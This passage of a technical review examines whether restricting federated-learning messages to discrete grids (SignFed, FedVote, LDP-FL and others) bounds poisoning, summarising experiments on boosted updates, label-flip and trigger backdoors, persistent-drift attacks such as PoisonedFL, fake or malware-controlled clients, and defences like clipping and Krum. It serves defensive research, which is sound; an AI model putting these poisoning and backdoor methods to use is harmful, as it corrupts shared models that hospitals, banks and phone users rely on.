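| 0.2 | 0.006% | 0.04 | 0.02 | 0.0013 |
| 1 | Practically none | 0.2 | 0.1 | 0.0067 |

Widening the range from 0.2 to 1 includes almost no more useful weights, but it makes the bound and the noise five times as large. Narrowing it to 0.05 cuts off a third of the weights, and adding clients or values cannot fix that. Extra values reduce the noise without loosening the bound, so a server that uses two values instead of 16 saves bandwidth but loses accuracy, with no improvement in the worst case.

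The trade-off is less severe when clients train within the range from the start. In a network with normalisation layers, multiplying all the weights of a layer by ten barely changes the output, which depends mainly on the weights' relative sizes. FedVote can therefore use a range of 1 without wasting most of it, because training spreads the weights across the whole interval.

FedBiF is further evidence that a fixed range need not reduce accuracy much. Its server sets the range to the largest weight in the current model, and averaging can't produce a larger one, so the weights never leave the range of the initial model. Accuracy still stayed close to that of unrestricted averaging.

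The same formula gives a limit on how far attackers can shift a weight, although Li and colleagues did not design FedBiF as a defence. If the server counts clients equally, f attackers can shift a weight by at most af/M in a round that trains the top bit, and that limit halves with each lower bit. On a two-value grid with the same range, they can shift it by up to 2af/M in every round. One remaining weakness is that the server rounds the average before sending it out, so a tiny shift near the midpoint between two grid values can move the weight by a full grid step, which is a/8 with four bits.

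### Ranges that clients choose

Update grids need a range that shrinks as training proceeds, and accurate methods often let clients set it. In *BIQ* (Gai, Yang and colleagues, AAAI 2026), each client chooses a range R for its update in every round and repeatedly halves the interval from −R to R. Each bit records which half contains the value, and the server decodes the bits to the midpoint of the last interval. With one bit, the grid would be −R/2 and +R/2. The experiments used three bits, which give eight intervals.

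A variant called WBIQ moves the decoded value towards the right end of its interval if the code has more ones and towards the left end if it has more zeros. With three bits, its permitted values are ±0.08R, ±0.42R, ±0.67R and ±R. On CIFAR-10 photographs spread evenly across 80 clients, 15 of which took part in each round, WBIQ reached 78.1 per cent accuracy, compared with 79.0 for ordinary averaging and 70.7 for stochastic rounding to three bits. The three methods ranked in the same order on uneven data and on a harder set with 200 classes.

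The range may account for much of BIQ's lead over stochastic rounding, which seems to contradict the case for unbiased messages because both versions of BIQ are biased. Gai and colleagues note that including the range makes their method send slightly more data than the others, which suggests that at least some of the others used a fixed range. Their convergence proof also requires the bias to shrink during training. For error functions with a single valley, the bias must fall roughly in inverse proportion to the round number, so the range has to shrink with the updates.

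In *FedBAT* (Li, Xu and colleagues, 2024), clients learn the range. A client first trains normally, then sets the range for each layer to the average size of that layer's weight changes. It continues training with the changes rounded to two values, adjusting both the changes and the range to reduce the rounding error. The method was up to 9 per cent more accurate than earlier two-value methods and sometimes more accurate than ordinary averaging.

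A defence cannot let clients choose the range, because attackers would choose a huge one. The server can get some of the benefit of client-chosen ranges by announcing a schedule of shrinking ranges in advance, which lowers both the rounding noise and the per-weight bound.

### Transformers and language models

Most work on large language models rounds small additions to a model instead of its weights. *FedFit* (Zou, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) fine-tuned Qwen2.5 models by training small correction matrices and leaving the original weights unchanged. All the corrections come from two short lists of numbers, which clients round before sending. Clients then add the rounding error to their next message. The models predicted text about as well as those from standard methods that send whole correction matrices, with up to 100 times less compression-adjusted traffic. The design assumes honest clients.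 Its error correction would also work if the server set the range, because every message would still have to consist of permitted values.

Achanta and Reed also train a short list of numbers, 1,280 in the photograph task, from which every client computes the same kind of correction to a trained network. Rounding this list to four bits left accuracy at 74.7 per cent, but the network had scored 74.6 per cent before any federated training, so a list of zeros would have done nearly as well. In a small language model, the unrounded list left the prediction error unchanged, while full averaging first reduced the error and then made it much worse. Achanta and Reed therefore provide little evidence about how rounding affects a model that still has a lot to learn.

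One attack test, in *FeedSign* (2025), used a large transformer. Each client helps fine-tune the model by voting with a single bit for the whole model, not one bit per weight. With one malicious client among five, the image transformer ViT-large kept its accuracy, while a related method without the one-bit restriction failed completely. In the same paper, a fine-tuned language model with 125 million weights had accuracy similar to that of a comparable method without federated clients.

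Grids that restrict each weight separately appear to have been tested against attacks only in small models, mostly image classifiers. Neither the loss of accuracy nor the value of the bound is known for a large language model trained this way.

### Savings in traffic and computation

Sending one bit per weight instead of 32 reduces the upload for a network with 11.2 million weights from 45 megabytes to 1.4. Over a mobile connection that uploads 5 megabits per second, each round's upload takes about two seconds instead of 72. With FedVote's 31 equally weighted clients, the server's reply needs five bits per weight, because each vote share has 32 possible values.

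Binary weights also let the finished model use less energy, because additions replace almost all multiplications. Yue and colleagues calculated that classifying 100 photographs would take 43 millijoules instead of 243, and the weights need a thirty-second of the memory. FedVote's clients still train with floating-point numbers, so this energy saving does not apply to training.

In *LBI-FL* (Ding, Zhang and colleagues, 2025), clients train with fewer than eight bits for the weights, the signals between layers and the gradients. A separately trained program chooses the number of bits as training proceeds. Communication fell eightfold compared with full precision. Clients needed less than half the computation, measured in single-bit operations. Accuracy fell by less than 2 per cent compared with eight-bit training, so the loss against full precision could be larger.

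Secure aggregation cancels much of the bandwidth saving. Even if 100 clients encode the two values as 0 and 1, their sum can take 101 values, so each encrypted entry needs at least seven bits. Compared with 32-bit entries, this reduces the size by a factor of only about 4.6.

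## When the bound helps in practice

Restricting weights to a grid reduces accuracy, so it is worthwhile only if it stops attacks that would otherwise succeed. That depends on whether the attack needs oversized messages, how many clients are malicious, how much the honest clients' data differ, and how long the attackers keep pushing the weights in the same direction.

The main early test used SignFed, the update grid from 2020 in which the server moves each weight by 0.001 in the direction given by the majority of clients' signs. The experiments in *Federated Learning in Adversarial Settings* had 1,000 clients, 100 of which took part in each round. Each client held 60 images of digits or clothing, 25 film reviews, or 500 photographs. Training lasted 400 rounds on photographs and 100 on the other tasks, so in the shorter runs no weight could move by more than 0.1 in total. The table shows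 the percentage accuracy without attackers.

| Task | Ordinary averaging | SignFed |
|---|---|---|
| Handwritten digits (MNIST) | 99 | 98 |
| Clothing (Fashion-MNIST) | 89 | 87 |
| Film reviews (IMDB) | 88 | 85 |
| Photographs (CIFAR-10) | 86 | 83 |

These figures come from each method's best round, so they slightly overstate how well both methods would perform in practice, where a server would need clean test data to find that round. The attack results below have the same bias.

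### Attacks that rely on large messages

In the first attack, each malicious client sent random numbers with a standard deviation of 200. In the second, the malicious clients pooled their data, trained by gradient ascent, which changes the weights to increase the error, and all sent the same result. Against ordinary averaging, they also multiplied this result by 10 on digits and by 20 on reviews. Ordinary averaging failed to converge under both attacks at every share of malicious clients tested. The table shows SignFed's accuracy in per cent.

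| Attack | Task | 10% malicious | 20% malicious | 40% malicious |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random values | Digits | 98 | 98 | 94 |
| Random values | Reviews | 86 | 86 | 54 |
| Gradient ascent | Digits | 98 | 98 | 79 |
| Gradient ascent | Reviews | 86 | 72 | 52 |

Reviews are either positive or negative, so 52 per cent accuracy is hardly better than guessing. When 60 per cent of clients were malicious, training failed in all four cases.

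Random attacks are easier to resist than coordinated ones because their signs mostly cancel. Among 100 clients, 40 random votes typically add up to about 6 in either direction, while 40 coordinated votes add up to 40. If attackers make up 20 per cent of clients and always vote against the right direction, they win on average unless honest clients vote for it more than 62.5 per cent of the time. If attackers make up 40 per cent, the threshold rises to 83 per cent. The review model probably failed earlier because clients with only 25 reviews each cast noisier votes.

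In the paper's theory, too, random votes do less harm than inverted signs. Random votes increase the noise term in the convergence limit by a factor of 1/(1 − α), where α is the attacker share, compared with the 1/(1 − 2α) that Bernstein and colleagues proved for inverted signs. At 40 per cent, these factors are 1.7 and 5. The first formula allows training to converge even when 60 per cent of clients send random votes, but in practice it didn't converge. The proof assumes one local step per round on a very large batch, while the clients in the digit experiment took 30 steps on batches of ten images.

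Both attacks on averaging used messages far larger than any honest one. Clipping updates at the server would also have removed the excess, but the experiments did not test this. The experiments therefore show how much a limit on message size helps, but not whether restricting messages to signs works better than other limits.

### Backdoors that honest clients can outvote

The backdoor tests used only ten clients, all of which took part in every round. In one test, the malicious clients labelled their photographs of aeroplanes as ships. To offset the effect of averaging, they multiplied their updates by seven when there was one attacker, by four when there were two, and by two when there were four. The table shows the percentage of aeroplanes that the shared model still recognised.

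| Malicious clients among ten | Ordinary averaging | SignFed |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 55 | 80 |
| 2 | 0 | 76 |
| 4 | 0 | 57 |

Overall accuracy stayed between 80 and 86 per cent in all six cases, so a routine accuracy check could have missed the damage. SignFed helped because it made boosting ineffective and the eight honest clients had correctly labelled aeroplanes of their own. Their updates could therefore outweigh those of the two clients that trained the model not to recognise aeroplanes.

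A similar test on digits, in which the attackers labelled fives as sevens, shows why the choice of the best round matters. Averaging and SignFed both recognised 99 per cent of fives in their best rounds. Under averaging with one attacker, accuracy on fives swung up and down throughout training, as the attacker implanted the error, the honest clients made large corrections in the next round, and the attacker implanted it again. Under SignFed, accuracy on fives rose to 99 per cent and stayed there.

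Enough attackers can outweigh the honest clients. In a different configuration, with up to 200 rounds of training, SignFed recognised 95 per cent of fives when 20 per cent of clients were malicious and none when 40 per cent were. In a clothing test where attackers labelled sandals as sneakers, the corresponding figures were 84 per cent and zero.

### Backdoors that meet no opposition

A backdoor does not need boosting if honest clients have no data that contradict it. The 2020 experiments tested this by removing all zeros from the honest clients' digits. The malicious clients kept their zeros, labelled them as ones, and did not boost their updates, even against averaging.

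Honest training then gives little reason to move a weight that matters only for recognising zeros. Under SignFed, honest clients still have to vote on it, so suppose they vote at random. With one attacker among ten clients, the nine honest votes favour the attacker's direction half the time. They go against it by a single vote in about 25 per cent of rounds, and the attacker turns these into ties, of which it wins half. The vote therefore goes the attacker's way in about 62 per cent of rounds. The table gives this probability, the resulting drift, and the percentage of zeros that the trained models read as ones.

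| Malicious clients among ten | Attackers win the vote | Expected drift in 100 rounds | Backdoor success, SignFed | Backdoor success, averaging |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 62% | 25 steps | 19% | 92% |
| 2 | 75% | 49 steps | 87% | 99% |
| 4 | 94% | 88 steps | 99% | 99% |

The second and third columns come from a simple model, not from measurements, but they fit the steep rise in the fourth. The model may also explain why one unboosted attacker did so much better against averaging. Under averaging, a client whose data favour neither direction for a weight sends a change close to zero, which does not oppose the attacker's change. A SignFed client must send +1 or −1 even then, and the resulting noise partly masks a lone attacker's change. If this explanation is right, the discrete messages gave some protection here in addition to the limit on size.

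SignFed's protection varied widely between tests, so the 19 per cent is not a reliable estimate of it. In the configuration with up to 200 rounds, the same backdoor succeeded on 97 per cent of zeros with 10 per cent malicious clients. In a clothing version, only malicious clients had T-shirts, which they labelled as trousers. That backdoor succeeded on no T-shirts with 10 per cent malicious clients, 12 per cent of them with 20 per cent, and 83 per cent with 40 per cent. The evidence is more encouraging when few clients are malicious. In the test mentioned earlier with 2 per cent malicious clients, the backdoor failed completely against SignFed but succeeded on 76 per cent of zeros under averaging, even without boosting.

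SignFed and averaging differed less on photographs when no honest client had images of aeroplanes. Even without an attack, the model classified 58 per cent of aeroplanes as ships, probably because both appear against a blue background. With one attacker among ten clients, this rose to 66 per cent under SignFed and 72 per cent under averaging.

The 2025 benchmark by Zhang and colleagues supports the distinction between attacks that need large messages and those that do not. It covers 15 attacks and 17 defences. None of the defences is a discrete scheme, but one clips the length of each update. Under attacks that manipulate updates directly, clipping raised average accuracy from 62.4 to 77.9 per cent on digits and from 57.2 to 65.4 per cent on photographs. Clipping made almost no difference against attacks that start from poisoned data, which succeeded 76.7 per cent of the time on digits under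 plain averaging and 75.6 per cent with clipping.

The benchmark also compares attacks whose poisoned data conflicts with honest clients' data and attacks whose poisoned data does not. Label flipping conflicts with the correctly labelled examples of the same class that honest clients hold, and its average success rates were 27 per cent on digits and 9 per cent on photographs. Backdoors with an image trigger, which no honest picture contains, reached 73 per cent on digits and 74 per cent on photographs.

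Defences that compare messages with one another did better than clipping. Krum reduced the average success of poisoned data on digits to 29 per cent. Taking the median of each weight, which is the same as a majority vote on a two-value grid, reduced it to 42 per cent. FLTrust, which compares each update with one the server trains on its own clean data, gave the best result, 19 per cent. Ordinary secure aggregation rules out both Krum and FLTrust.

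### Attackers who send only permitted values

A grid can be unsafe with 10 per cent malicious clients even when honest clients have data to oppose the attack, although SignFed's results may suggest otherwise. *On Evaluating the Poisoning Robustness of Federated Learning under Local Differential Privacy* (2025) found this when it attacked LDP-FL, the only discrete protocol of the three privacy protocols it tested. LDP-FL is the two-value scheme of Sun and colleagues described earlier, which widens its range to protect privacy.

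Two of 20 clients were malicious, and the server averaged all messages. Besides training for maximum error, some attackers estimated what the honest clients would send and compensated for it. Under LDP-FL, every message the server received contained only permitted values, so a range check would have passed them all. The next table shows the percentage of test images that the shared model misclassified, which would be about 90% with guessing. The third column gives the permitted magnitude as a multiple of the largest weight, calculated from the formula for LDP-FL.

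| Task | Privacy setting ε | Relative range | No attack | Random permitted values | Strongest attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Digits | 0.75 | 2.79 | 11 | 56 | 89 |
| Clothing | 1 | 2.16 | 19 | 55 | 89 |
| Photographs, small network | 2.5 | 1.18 | 33 | 61 | 90 |
| Photographs, larger network | 2.5 | 1.18 | 22 | 32 | 86 |

The wide range explains part of the damage. With ε = 0.75, two attackers can shift a weight near zero by 28 per cent of the weights' own range. Rounding noise was also severe with only 20 clients, and ε was already close to the value at which training fails. Training was stable at ε = 0.674 but collapsed at 0.673, where the relative range is 3.08. This may be why random values did so much harm on digits, although SignFed withstood a much larger share of random voters.

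On photographs, the range was only 18 per cent wider than the weights required, so privacy does not explain those results. Two attackers could shift a weight near zero by about 12 per cent of the weights' range, and the larger network still became almost useless. An attack can therefore ruin the model while staying within the per-weight bound in every round.

SignFed limits how far the model can move in each round much more tightly than LDP-FL does. An LDP-FL server replaces the whole model with the average of new two-value messages in every round, while a SignFed server moves each weight by 0.001. SignFed's tests against reversed training also used five times as many clients per round. The two studies used different attacks and networks, so they do not prove that update grids are safer in general. But an attacker who wants to ruin a model within 50 or 100 rounds can move the weights further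 on a wide weight grid than on an update grid with a tiny step.

The limit on message size helped LDP-FL in one comparison with the study's other two protocols, which accept continuous values of any size. Attackers bypassed the privacy rules and used a simple form of malicious training on the larger photograph network. The error rate reached 90 per cent under both of the other protocols, but 52 per cent under LDP-FL, where the attackers still had to choose between the two permitted values. More elaborate attacks removed most of this advantage.

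Adding a filter helped more. When Multi-Krum filtered the clients' messages before averaging and three of 20 clients were malicious, LDP-FL's error rate on clothing stayed at about 19 per cent under four attacks. Attacks tailored to the filter did significant damage on digits and clothing only once 20 to 25 per cent of the clients were malicious, but on photographs one or two in 20 were enough. LDP-FL can use such a filter because its privacy comes from random rounding at each client, so the server may read individual messages.

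### Uneven data

Attackers can change a weight more easily when the honest clients' data differ. Suppose that a weight on the grid of −1 and +1 helps the model recognise one class. If all honest clients have examples of this class and train the weight to 0.9, the attackers need a share of more than 47 per cent to make the average negative. If only a third of the honest clients have examples and the others leave the weight at zero, the honest mean is 0.3 and the attackers need just over 23 per cent.

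The experiments on LDP-FL tested this with Multi-Krum on digits. When the clients' classes were clearly uneven, three malicious clients out of 20 could stop the shared model from converging. With nearly even data, the same number did little damage. The discrete scheme was the most robust of the three protocols in this test, as the two continuous ones failed with two malicious clients on uneven data.

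Zhang and colleagues found the same trend in continuous defences. When clients trained on digits and sent a message after every step, all 17 defences lost accuracy under attack as the data became uneven. Accuracy fell from 82.6 to 61.8 per cent with clipping, and from 91.9 to 52.3 per cent with the median of each weight. Majority votes on a grid may also lose accuracy on uneven data, because they decide each weight in the same way as the median.

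Uneven data affects backdoors differently. A backdoor's success depends on whether enough honest clients hold examples that contradict it, which a server that cannot see the data has no direct way to check. The zeros experiment is an extreme case of uneven data, since only the malicious clients hold examples of one class. A less extreme case might be a hospital that is the only one treating a rare disease. If that hospital is malicious, no other member's training will correct what the model learns from it about the disease.

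### Pushing in the same direction for thousands of rounds

The early SignFed tests lasted 40 to 400 rounds. Xie and colleagues tested PoisonedFL, their attack that keeps pushing each weight in the same randomly chosen direction, over 6,000 rounds of training on images of digits and clothing and 10,000 rounds on photographs, so the attack had much longer to work.

The attackers added 240 fake clients to 1,200 genuine ones, so 17 per cent of all clients were fake. A tenth of all clients took part in each round. The attackers did not know which defence the server used. The tests covered plain averaging and eight defences on five tasks. In 29 of these 45 combinations, the shared model ended up no more accurate than guessing.

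None of the eight defences used a discrete grid. Clipping is the closest, because it also limits how much a client can contribute in one round. Here, the server clipped every update to the average length of the honest updates, a tighter limit than a real server could set without knowing which clients were honest. The table shows the error rate under clipping, in per cent.

| Task | No attack | Most damaging of seven earlier attacks | PoisonedFL |
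|---|---|---|---|
| Digits | 2 | 31 | 90 |
| Clothing | 16 | 44 | 86 |
| Purchase records | 8 | 26 | 71 |
| Photographs | 35 | 90 | 90 |

On the first three tasks, clipping limited the earlier attacks but not PoisonedFL. Clipping shortens a malicious update without changing its direction, so the shortened updates still add up over thousands of rounds.

A grid should have the same weakness, although this is an inference because the study did not test one. Suppose 17 of 100 SignFed clients always vote to increase some weight and the honest clients vote at random. The attackers win about 97 per cent of the votes, so the weight rises by 94 steps in 100 rounds. With SignFed's step of 0.001, the total movement is less than 0.1 after 100 rounds but about 5.6 after 6,000. On a weight grid, the range stops the drift earlier, but the earlier formula for accumulated shifts implies that unopposed weights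 also approach that limit within a few dozen rounds. The early results on SignFed are therefore weak evidence about training runs that last thousands of rounds.

On photographs, even fake clients equal to 5 per cent of the genuine ones broke six of the eight defences, all except Multi-Krum and FLAME, which filters updates by their direction. PoisonedFL worked equally well on even and uneven data, whereas the earlier attacks did better on uneven data. It relies on persistence, so it doesn't need disagreement among honest clients to conceal it.

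A server might try to detect attackers by looking for clients whose updates change little between rounds. Xie and colleagues tested a detector that removes clients whose update signs change unusually rarely. It identified the fake clients until the attackers began to vary a small part of their messages, and then it detected none. On a weight grid, such a detector would also have trouble telling honest clients from attackers, because an honest client whose weights have settled near −1 and +1 sends almost the same message in every round.

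This kind of detection requires a record of each client, which large systems may never build up. If a million phones have enrolled and the server samples 100 per round, each phone takes part about once in 10,000 rounds.

### How many clients an attacker can control

Most of the experiments above assume that attackers control 10 to 40 per cent of the clients. Mouri, Ridowan and Adnan (2026), in *XFED*, note that earlier research puts the share needed for a successful attack at about 20 per cent, which is 200,000 devices in a system with a million participants. Many attacks also need these devices to exchange information and send matching updates, as a botnet would. Mouri and colleagues cite Shejwalkar and colleagues (2022), who argue that such coordinated attacks are impractical because of their cost and the risk of detection.

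Later work has proposed two ways around this objection. Xie and colleagues assume that the attacker simulates phones on a computer instead of compromising real ones, which takes few resources if anyone can join. Mouri and colleagues reply that fake clients have to get past the system's checks on new participants, and propose malware on real devices instead. Each infected device would work out its own malicious update without contacting the others, and all would share the same aim because they run the same code. In their tests, an attack of this kind got past eight defences.

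Both proposals show that the difficulty of coordination is a weak argument for safety, though neither shows that attackers have reached a 20 per cent share of a real system. The argument is weaker still on a grid, because attackers who all send the same extreme values gain little from telling each other the exact size of their messages. The attackers' main obstacle is still reaching a large enough share, and the server can make this harder by verifying that each client is a real device with its own owner.

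### Rare attackers in a large population

Suppose instead that 0.1 per cent of clients are malicious. This is an assumption, not a measured figure, and it still means 1,000 devices in a population of a million. If the server samples 100 clients at random, the probability that a round contains at least one attacker is

1 − 0.999^100 ≈ 0.095

or 9.5 per cent. Two or more attackers appear together in fewer than 0.5 per cent of rounds. The table extends the calculation to other shares. The last column gives the largest shift of one weight on a grid of range 1, for the average number of attackers in the affected rounds.

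| Malicious share of a million clients | Malicious clients | Rounds with at least one attacker | Average number of attackers in those rounds | Largest shift |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01% | 100 | 1% | 1.0 | 0.02 |
| 0.1% | 1,000 | 9.5% | 1.1 | 0.02 |
| 1% | 10,000 | 63% | 1.6 | 0.03 |
| 10% | 100,000 | Practically all | 10 | 0.2 |
| 20% | 200,000 | Practically all | 20 | 0.4 |

Sampling does not protect an undefended average. If 0.1 per cent of devices are malicious, an attacker takes part about once every ten or eleven rounds, and one boosted message is enough to replace the whole model. Even with only 100 malicious devices in a million, an attacker would take part about ten times in 1,000 rounds.

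A limited range makes the greatest difference here. The same attacker can shift a weight by at most 0.02, and an average of ten rounds pass before the next attacker appears. If honest training closes half of any gap in each round, less than a thousandth of the shift remains by then. Weights that honest training does not adjust still drift, but with the attackers' average share at 0.1 per cent, they take about 700 rounds to move halfway to the end of a weight grid. Clipping would provide a similar benefit, for the reasons given earlier.

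No experiment above tests a grid at such a low share. The closest is the SignFed test with 2 per cent malicious clients, in which the backdoor on zeros failed completely. Persistent attacks call for caution because sampling fewer clients does not weaken them. Xie and colleagues varied the fraction of clients taking part in each round from 1 to 100 per cent in tests on clothing images, and PoisonedFL did almost equally well throughout. The number of attackers fluctuates more when the sample is small, but over thousands of rounds the drift depends on their average share.

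### Small consortia

In a consortium of ten hospitals or banks, one malicious member has a 10 per cent share and can usually attack in every round, because all members usually take part. On a weight grid of range 1, it can shift each weight by up to 0.2 per round, ten times as far as a single attacker among 100 sampled phones. With six members, the limit is 0.33.

Rounding also adds more noise to the average when there are so few clients. On a two-value grid, the average of ten honest messages for a weight near zero has a standard deviation of about 0.32, compared with 0.1 for 100 messages. A consortium therefore loses more accuracy to a coarse grid, and its bound is also weaker.

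SignFed's ten-client backdoor tests correspond to this setting. One malicious member could not make the model misread fives, because the other nine also had fives. It had some success making the model misread zeros, which no other member had. Members of a real consortium often join because their data differ, so some are likely to hold cases that nobody else can check.

Outsiders have a much harder time joining a consortium, though. Xie and colleagues acknowledge that banks and hospitals usually go through verification before they train together, which makes fake members unlikely. Mouri and colleagues add that breaking into several well-protected institutions at once would be extremely difficult. Neither point rules out one dishonest or compromised member, which reaches a 10 per cent share on its own. The same few members take part in every round, so the server can keep a record of each one's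 messages, and the consortium can audit a member whose updates look suspicious.
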